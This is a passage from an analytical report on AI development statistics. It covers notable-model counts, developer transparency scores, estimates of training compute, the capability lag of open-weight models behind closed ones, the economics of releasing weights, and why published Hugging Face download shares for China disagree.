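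The later data also cast doubt on one of the chapter's headline findings. Both versions open by stating that fewer notable models appeared in 2025 than in 2024. The February data supported this, with 95 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024. By April the 2025 count had reached 102, while the chart of release types still showed 98 for 2024. That chart may omit some models, so the 2024 total could be higher, but an apparent fall in the most recent year is weak evidence while Epoch AI is still adding models for that year.

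Proportions changed much less than totals. Industry's share fell from 91.6% to 91.2%, the top three developers' share stayed at 44%, and the United States had about 1.7 times as many models as China on both dates. The April figures are better for totals. The April version also corrects at least one estimate elsewhere in the chapter. It says GPT-4o's annual water use might exceed the drinking water needs of 1.2 million people, rather than 12 million.

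### What a count of models measures

Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch AI's list is a manual selection, not a census. A count drawn from it depends on which models the curators consider notable and how often a company releases new versions, because each listed release is counted separately.

Successive releases may have little new pretraining behind them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training (lower is better). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in December 2026, gives the loss as 0.279 for all three. Their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index nevertheless rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Counting these releases would therefore overstate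 how often Anthropic had built a much stronger base model.

The list also gives every model the same weight. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and xAI's Grok 4 each count as one, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1.

Ranking companies by training compute instead of number of models changes their order. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, found in December 2026 that the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Alibaba ranked third by number of models in 2025 but made none of these seven, while Meta is represented despite its few recent releases. The compute ranking is incomplete because many of the newest leading models have no compute figure.

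Neither method covers unreleased models. Anthropic's figures include three, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, which Anthropic's staff already use, scored 186.3 on the internal index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than any it had put on sale. A list of public releases at the end of 2026 therefore leaves out the strongest models at both companies.

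### Access to weights and code

Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 through an API, making it the most common release method. That was up from 30 of 98 in 2024 and 20 of 119 in 2023, and Stanford HAI dates the rise to 2020. Unrestricted open weights came second. API releases have grown fastest, but a substantial group of leading developers still publishes weights without restriction.

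Developers now release training code for a much smaller share of notable models. In 2020 they withheld it for 25 of 50 models and made it open source for nearly as many. In 2025 they withheld it for 80 of 95 and made it open source for four. The withheld share for 2025 is 79% in the later data, down from 84%, because six of the seven models that Epoch AI had added by April have unknown code status. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that developers were more open.

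Without the code, outsiders cannot repeat the training or check how the developer did it. Downstream developers can still fine-tune the weights with their own software, so adaptation could grow even as code disclosure declined.

### What open and closed developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models as of May 2025. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 89% of the indicator scores, and the companies could then contest the results.

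The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Much of the fall may come from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, half as many as in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers had to search public documents.

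Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the three highest scorers. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 although it submitted a report in both years, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The new criteria affect that comparison too, but OpenAI lost only 14 points and Google six under them, so the change in criteria probably does not explain all of Meta's 29-point drop.

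Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight flagship. Their transparency scores averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight companies with closed flagships. The open group's average was higher only because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have had the most influence of the five, averaged 30, which is below the closed companies' average.

A company's customer base seems to affect how much it discloses more than its release policy does. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer's flagship model is closed. On the indicators for data, computing power and labour, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The index covers too few companies to separate the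 effect of having business customers from that of IBM's unusual effort. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition.

The gap between open and closed developers is widest for facts about the model itself. This table gives the share of indicators that ten of the companies satisfied in three areas:

| Company | Flagship | Model information | Training data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
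| IBM | Open weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | 75% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | Open weights | 75% | 20% | 22% |
| AI21 Labs | Open weights | 75% | 0% | 22% |
| Alibaba | Open weights | 75% | 20% | 11% |
| Writer | API | 75% | 40% | 100% |
| Anthropic | API | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | API | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| xAI | API | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | API | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Publishing weights makes some of this disclosure unavoidable, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and examine its architecture. It does not require a company to describe the training data, and most open developers reveal little about that data beyond its quantity. Only IBM, among the five, released code that others could use to train the model.

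Closed developers have since disclosed more. In 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how a laboratory divides its computing power and gave a first snapshot of how Anthropic divides its own. Anthropic did not satisfy the transparency index's indicator for this in 2025. OpenAI published its pretraining loss figures in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. None of these disclosures gives the training compute of a named model.

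### Estimating what developers withhold

Only IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues how much compute their final training run used. For most other companies, the figures in public databases are estimates. About half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models Epoch AI believes used the most compute disclose the least.

Epoch AI estimates training compute using one of three methods, based on the hardware and the length of the run, the parameters and training data, or benchmark scores. Meta published the inputs for the first two methods for Llama 2-70B, but analysts must guess them for a closed model. The hardware method, for instance, requires the number format used in training, because most recent chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch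 AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The estimate for the same chips running for the same number of weeks could therefore be 10²⁶ or 2 × 10²⁶ operations, depending on the format.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that public estimates had typically been too high.

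Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates for Claude, worked out the next day where they had gone wrong, in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That assumed 650 billion active parameters (those that take part in processing each token) and 120 training tokens for each of them:

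6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁶

Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10²⁵

The new total is about a quarter of the old one, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. Analysts who do not know the amount of training data usually assume it is proportional to the number of parameters. With r tokens for each of N parameters, compute is 6rN², so doubling the estimated size of the model quadruples the compute estimate. Nesov had inferred that size partly from Anthropic's profit margin on serving the model, which required guessing how fully the company used its chips.

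Nesov's hardware estimate fell by less than his compute estimate because he had assumed 8-bit training and now thinks 16-bit more likely. Chips run at half the speed in 16-bit, so a quarter of the operations needs half the chips, or about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. Both estimates are guesses, and Nesov adjusted the new one to fit Kaplan's statement.

Benchmark scores are the least reliable guide to a model's training compute when training methods improve quickly, and Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 give about the same result with a third of the compute. If so, an analyst who estimated the compute of a model trained this way by comparing its scores with those of older models would overestimate it about threefold.

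Reinforcement learning adds another error to estimates of a base model's strength from capability scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. An analyst working back from the scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that o3 had the stronger base model.

### How far Kaplan's statement reaches

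Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations without contradicting it, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for Fable 5. Anthropic has not published totals for individual models. It also has a policy interest in the subject, having argued since June 2026 that laws identifying large developers by training compute should set their threshold at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. Still, Anthropic knows its own totals, which outsiders can only infer.

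The statement does not cover other developers. Epoch AI's highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than nine times the ceiling Kaplan gave for most Claude models. OpenAI may have used that much compute, or the estimate may be too high for the same reasons Nesov's was. OpenAI has not published a figure that would show which is true.

As a result, two common uses of compute data look less reliable. Stanford HAI reports that training compute has continued to rise even though developers have stopped disclosing parameter counts, because analysts can estimate compute independently. They can do so only to a limited extent for closed American models, and Stanford HAI concedes that it cannot fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese training compute for recent years. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" according to how its compute ranks at release,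 which is likely to miss models that reached the frontier through better methods. Estimates for open-weight models are more reliable, since Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta all disclosed how much data they used and anyone can count the parameters.

Chips are just as important when training runs are smaller. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The final run can be a small part of the cost even for a small model. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 cost about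 $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run.

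## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, and who can afford to make them?

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Estimates from the autumn, which cover narrower skills, are closer to seven months. Companies, many of them Chinese, make nearly all the strongest open-weight models.

### How a score becomes a number of months

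Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates, averaged over the period.

For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, or 7.8 points more. Kimi K2.6 trailed closed models by at least five months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, had already passed 151.6 by November 18, 2025.

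However, the scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 passes that test against Gemini 3 Pro but not against GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the lead on December 11, its lag falls to just over four months.

Under this lenient rule, the average lag of four months is roughly the time it takes for the difference in scores to become statistically undetectable. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Six months also fits the average gap of 8 points better, since that is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

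An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a gap of 7 points. The 90% interval for the lag was 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the newer figure. The earlier study also averaged over score levels, not over days as the newer one did, so the two results are weak evidence that the gap has widened. The gap has varied a lot. It closed in mid-2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

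### Why points and months can disagree

Stanford HAI's AI Index directly compares the scores of open and closed models in its chapter on technical performance. The gap in points measures how much worse the open model does on a test today. The gap can also be measured in months, by how long ago closed models reached the open model's score. The two measures can differ widely because scores rise much faster on some tests than on others.

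Amazon (2026) published results for 13 open and closed models when it released its open-weight model, Ergo, in December. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a public test of scientific work, Moonshot's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 35.7. That was about half of Claude Fable 5.2's 70.2 but well above the 6.3 scored by GPT-5.5, a leading closed model from April. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was less than two points behind the best closed model, but all 13 models scored between 78 and 91, so a small gap means little.

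The same thing happens with other indices. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 still scored nine points below Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in June 2026.

Both kinds of gap compare existing models, so neither is a forecast. A six-month lag means that closed models reached the open model's level six months ago. Open models may not match today's best closed model six months from now, particularly after a large jump by the closed developers.

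### Why the true gap is probably larger

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, as with Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

Amazon's results are consistent with the first concern. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model. On a software engineering test that Amazon built from its own work and kept out of training, it scored 58.6, against 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's own model, Ergo, on eight of the nine public tests but lost to it on all three of Amazon's private ones. Ergo may have had an advantage on the private tests because Amazon chose the tasks and trained the model, but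 that would not explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did so well on them.

Secrecy explains only part of the difference, though, because several public tests also show wide gaps. On ProgramBench, the best open model scored 24.1 and the best closed one scored 68.8. The gap seems to be widest on tests of long, difficult tasks.

The autumn estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October 16 that put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. Another, from September 23, found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, though it used only 60 photos from three builds. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged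 that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. These estimates don't establish that the overall gap has grown since May, because the general index covers many other skills. A lag of about half a year is a reasonable summary of the 2026 evidence.

A model half a year behind can still be good enough for a particular job, including a harmful one. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates.

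Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. A buyer may accept an older level of performance to save 90% but not to save 15%.

### The builders of the largest open models

The largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion parameters. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, with 55 billion active per token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in late October, has about a trillion, The Next Web reported. Kimi K3, the July model that preceded K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to Tunguz.

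The table gives scores from Amazon's comparison. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and has an obvious interest in the result.

| Model | Builder | DeepSWE (public) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | AI SWE (Amazon's private test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
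| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, United States | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, United States | 71.3 | 65.2 | 85.3 |

At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Chinese open models had been the strongest on most benchmarks for over a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was slightly behind the Chinese model MiniMax M2. Ergo narrows the gap, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads on most public tests.

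The leading open models of early 2026 took surprisingly little computation to train. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which scored less than two points higher and came out almost six months earlier. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and analysts have overestimated closed models before. But the Kimi figure allows a rough estimate of cost. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so at 40% of that rate the run would take

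5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $8 million. The full cost is higher because it includes salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. A well-funded start-up can afford a project of this size, but most university departments cannot.

### Nonprofit and university builders

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the best-known nonprofit builder. It publishes training data and code as well as weights, so outsiders can study how it made its models. Its OLMo 2 13B, built with the University of Washington and New York University, took 4.6 × 10²³ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3, released the same month, took about seven times as many. By the same rough method as above, the OLMo training run would have cost well under $1 million.

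Universities also build models with companies. Epoch AI, for example, credits Tsinghua University as a co-builder of Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Other universities adapt existing models. Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model from a group that included the University of California, Berkeley, was a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA.

Better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B and outscored it in December 2024, five months after Meta released the Llama model. Because these improvements help richer competitors as well as small builders, a nonprofit can keep getting better without catching up.

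Full disclosure also comes from for-profit companies such as Nvidia, which released its 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with the training data and recipes, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. The model's low scores in Amazon's comparison suggest that, for now, users have to choose between full disclosure and the best performance on long tasks.

### Why companies give weights away

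A company that publishes weights loses some of the revenue it could earn by charging for access, but it may make the money back on something else. Nvidia sells chips, and every popular open model gives people a reason to buy more of them. Amazon rents out computing power. Its open-weight model, Ergo, can run on other companies' hardware, but Amazon optimised it for its own Trainium chips and offers the fastest speeds only through its own cloud, according to TechCrunch's report in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the model and a new chip system as a joint attempt to offer businesses cheaper AI.

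Customer demand is another reason. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. They also asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

These motives can change. In 2024, Meta explained its open releases by saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. Amazon's comparison includes a separate version called Muse Spark Open.

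### What openness earns now and later

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to measure how much of the motive lies in the future. In their economic model, a builder first decides how open to make a model. Downstream developers then choose which model to build on, according to how attractive each one is:

attractiveness = A·q + β·O + γ·q·O + α·p + other factors

Here q is the model's quality, O is its openness on a scale up to 1, and p is the price of using it. More adoption now also improves the builder's next model, because downstream developers publish data, find faults and discover better ways to fine-tune:

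next q = ρ·q + θ·E + η·ln(size) + chance

E is the number of downstream developers, and θ measures how much the builder learns from them. Openness has a cost, too, since rivals can copy what the builder reveals. A builder that weighs all this rationally will increase openness until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

marginal cost = φ·X₁ + ν·X₂

X₁ is the extra adoption today and X₂ is the discounted improvement in future models. The coefficients φ and ν measure how much the builder values each.

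Jamison and Yu's data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, between July 2023 and October 2025. They measure adoption by the number of downstream developers building on each model on Hugging Face each month. They take their quality measure from Artificial Analysis and score openness themselves, giving each model 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of six criteria: weights, licence, data disclosure, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running.

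They find that openness attracts developers to weaker models but not to the strongest ones. Its effect on adoption is 6.45 − 14.92q, where q is model quality. The effect is clearly positive at the median quality of 0.17 and turns negative above 0.43. They suggest that openness is worth less for stronger models because most developers can't run models that large themselves.

The openness scoring could produce some of this pattern. Two of the six scores depend on whether ordinary hardware can handle the model, so small models count as more open. DeepSeek-R1 gets zero for fine-tuning and 0.42 overall, although anyone may download and modify it. The adoption equation does not control for size, and small models may attract more developers simply because they are cheap to adapt. The licence scores are also inconsistent, since the rubric gives Meta's Llama licence 0.5 but Llama-3.2-3B gets 1.

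Jamison and Yu find that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs over the same period. Builders must therefore expect the rest of the return later, which Jamison and Yu attribute to better future models and the users those models attract. Qwen is a partial exception. It is the only one of the four builders analysed separately to show a statistically significant short-term return, perhaps because Alibaba sells hosted access to Qwen through its cloud business.

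The "less than half" figure is very uncertain. Jamison and Yu have no data on what openness costs or earns. They assume that each adopter is worth 2.5 units of short-term benefit and infer the cost from the builders' choices. They then use that cost to estimate the benefit and get 0.03, over 80 times less than they assumed. They tried repeating the two steps until the assumed and estimated benefits matched, but the results were unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the size of the estimates enormously, but each time the model could explain the choices only by including a long-term benefit.

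That supports the conclusion that builders do not open their models for immediate revenue alone. It is weaker evidence that they do it to learn from downstream developers, because the same long-run term could also reflect any other lasting motive, such as selling more chips, weakening a competitor or pleasing a government. The direct estimate of learning is also imprecise. A hundred more downstream developers are associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, but this estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level.

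### The Chinese strategy as a US commission sees it

In China, the government is part of the explanation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes open models as a way China could lead in AI despite having fewer advanced chips. The commission advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China, and the paper treats AI as a contest between the US and China.

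In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese developers attract users around the world by publishing weights and charging low prices, and the models improve as people build on them. By March 2026 Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. In January, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. Prices are low partly because customers in China are reluctant to pay for software. The government also subsidises access to models, and some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half.

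In the second, physical loop, cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics, where they generate specialised data that developers can use to improve later models. Luong argues that American export controls on chips slow the first loop but do little to slow the second, because using a model takes much less computing power than training one at the frontier.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it out of necessity. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on capital projects for AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate of Chinese spending is $98 billion. A company that cannot match its rivals' computing power has good reason to let outsiders help improve and distribute its models.

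Alibaba publishes many of its models but keeps some of the strongest to itself, so the claim that China has gone "all in" on openness is too strong. Luong's own comparison of the two countries' largest models uses Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the Chinese example, and Epoch AI lists that model as available only through an API. The same is true of Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026.

Both loops also depend on the builder getting information back from users. A factory that runs downloaded weights on its own servers does not automatically send Alibaba or DeepSeek any data. The builder learns only from what users publish, what they agree to share, and what passes through its own paid service. Amazon markets Ergo on the promise that companies can keep their prompts and data to themselves. The more customers choose open weights for that reason, the less their use will improve the builder's next model.

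## What does a download count, and why do published shares disagree?

Four estimates of China's share of model downloads on Hugging Face, all published between late 2025 and spring 2026, range from 17% to 56%. Most of the spread comes from whether the total includes models published by individuals and online groups, which have no country, and whether repeated requests by the same user count every time. China leads the United States in all four estimates, by 1 to 21 percentage points.

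### What Hugging Face records

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site chooses a "query file" for each model and adds one download whenever its servers receive a request for that file. By default this is a small settings file such as config.json, but some software libraries have their own rules. The weights of a large model may fill dozens of files, so if the site counted every file, one person fetching one model could register dozens of downloads.

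A counted download does not always transfer a model. Hugging Face also counts HEAD requests, in which a program asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program that already has the weights can add a download just by checking whether the settings file has changed.

Automated software makes many of these requests. Developers often test their programs after every change, and the tests may load a small model each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests load Meta's OPT-125M and so add many downloads that reflect little real use. Lambert and Brand suspect that testing adds the most downloads to small models with unusual architectures, because developers can test one of them in place of every model of that type. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) point out in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model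 public downloads* that people can also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular.

Other uses add little to the count. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy, and cloud providers keep cached copies for their customers. Downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, aren't included, so the count probably misses some use of Chinese models within China. A model can even show zero downloads while people are using it. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, this happens when a model's folder has no recognised query file.

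Automated tests mostly inflate the counts of small models, while company deployments and cloud caches are likely to hide more use of large models than of small ones. Raw downloads therefore probably overstate how much people prefer small models. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads.

### How Longpre and colleagues filter the data

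Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for the past 30 days and a running total. Longpre and colleagues used the company's internal records, which gave them weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025. They count at most one download per user per model per day, so a test that loads a model 1,000 times on Monday counts once, while a person who loads it once a day for 30 days counts 30 times. Automated use that recurs daily is also counted each day.

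Outsiders cannot easily reproduce this count. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that even the download figures provided to a model's own publisher can count the same user more than once. To count unique users, publishers need records of individual requests, which Hugging Face sells as an extra to its largest customers.

Deduplication greatly reduces download counts. The paper's deduplicated dataset contains 2.2 billion downloads over more than five years. Its public dashboard, which does not deduplicate, shows about 6.1 billion for 2025 alone, even though it counts only models in their first year.

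The cut-off of 200 downloads leaves 851,000 of Hugging Face's 1.88 million models. Four trained annotators examined the 2,875 models that had made the weekly top 200 for details that the site does not record reliably, such as training methods and data sources. Weekly sampling includes models that were popular only briefly, which an all-time ranking would miss.

Longpre and colleagues also count a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded. Otherwise, they argue, outdated software that keeps loading old models would distort the results. When they removed the age limit, older models for classifying text and images stayed prominent for years after their release. Shortening the limit to six months produced the same main trends as the one-year limit, but sharper.

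But the age limit also removes real use. The paper's ranking for August 2024 to August 2025 includes only models created in that period, so it excludes Meta's Llama 3.1, released a few weeks earlier in July 2024. People were still using Llama 3.1 heavily, and in Lambert and Brand's data from May 2026, its 8-billion-parameter chat version was the most downloaded model of its size, with 152 million downloads. The age limit therefore probably lowers the American share for that year.

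For their charts of change over time, Longpre and colleagues credit a derivative's downloads to the developer of the original model. They find the original model by tracing the listed parents, following the first one listed if a model has several.

Their table of national shares, the source of the 17.1% figure, does not seem to work this way. Its description mentions only the age limit, and its leading developer is lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. That group repackages other developers' models, so its share would be close to zero if the table credited downloads to the original builders.

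### How the ATOM Report differs

Lambert and Brand ask more narrowly which language models people are adopting. Their list covers about 1,500 prominent open models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text. It leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search.

For November 2023 to July 10, 2025, Lambert and Brand use monthly download figures for six leading developers, supplied by Hugging Face. Since then, they have recorded every public model's running download total each day and calculated new downloads from the increases. They do not deduplicate downloads by user. They removed abnormal spikes from the older data, using a limit based on 2.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the daily values), but have not filtered the newer data.

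Because the filter stopped in 2025, the report probably overstates recent growth a little and slightly favours models that became popular late. About two-thirds of Qwen's 942 million downloads came after August 2025, compared with one-third of Llama's 476 million. If the filter would have removed a tenth of those later downloads, Qwen's total would fall by about 6.5% and Llama's by about 3%, which is too little to change which country leads.

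Another weakness of the daily method is that Hugging Face's running totals sometimes fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a developer reported that the total for Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between June 8 and 13, 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10% over the same days. A Hugging Face employee called this a known issue but did not give the cause. Anyone subtracting one day's total from the next would have recorded negative downloads. The ATOM Report's regional figures stop in March, before these falls, but its data has since become a dashboard that updates daily, according to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

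Lambert and Brand assign each model to the United States, China or Europe according to the developer's headquarters. They have no category for other regions, and they list the Israeli company AI21 Labs as American. Downloads for the three regions add up to 2.04 billion, but Lambert and Brand elsewhere put the total for all tracked models at over 3 billion. They do not explain the difference, though the spike filter may account for some of it.

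### Four figures for China's share

The 44.2% figure comes from the dashboard, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces the table. The dashboard seems to credit downloads to whoever published the file, since Praas and colleagues found repackagers such as the MLX community among its popular creators.

| Source | China's share | Models | Period | What counts | Who gets credit |
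|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, paper | 17.1% | All types, under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | One download per user, model and day | Apparently the publisher; individuals and online groups have no country |
| Dashboard, in The Decoder | 44.2% | All types, under a year old | 2025 | Repeated downloads included | Apparently the publisher; individuals and online groups have no country |
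| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 41% | Probably under a year old | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | About 1,500 language models of any age | November 2023 to March 2026 | Repeated downloads included; spikes removed until July 2025 | The developer of the listed model |

**Publishers without a country.** To protect privacy, Longpre and colleagues do not assign countries to individuals. They also put organisations without a national headquarters in an "international/online" category. Together these publishers have 57.6% of the downloads in the paper's table, so only 42.4% belong to any country. China's share of that part is

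17.1 ÷ 42.4 = 40%

On the dashboard, publishers with no assigned country have only 21.1% of downloads. Excluding them raises China's share from 44.2% to 56%, or about 12 points. The same exclusion adds 23 points to the paper's figure.

**Repeated downloads.** China's share of downloads is 40% in the paper and 56% on the dashboard when both leave out publishers without a country. Timing explains some of the gap, because the dashboard covers late 2025, when Chinese models were gaining quickly. Repeated downloads probably explain much of the rest, since counting them also seems to change which Chinese developer leads. In the paper's deduplicated table, DeepSeek has 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, which include repeats, Qwen had 942 million by March 2026, while DeepSeek had 128 million in January. Qwen offers many small models that suit automated use, and Praas and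 colleagues note that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 do much better when each user counts once. Longpre and colleagues warn in the preprint that the dashboard gives "slightly different results" from the paper, but the published shares for China differ by 27 points.

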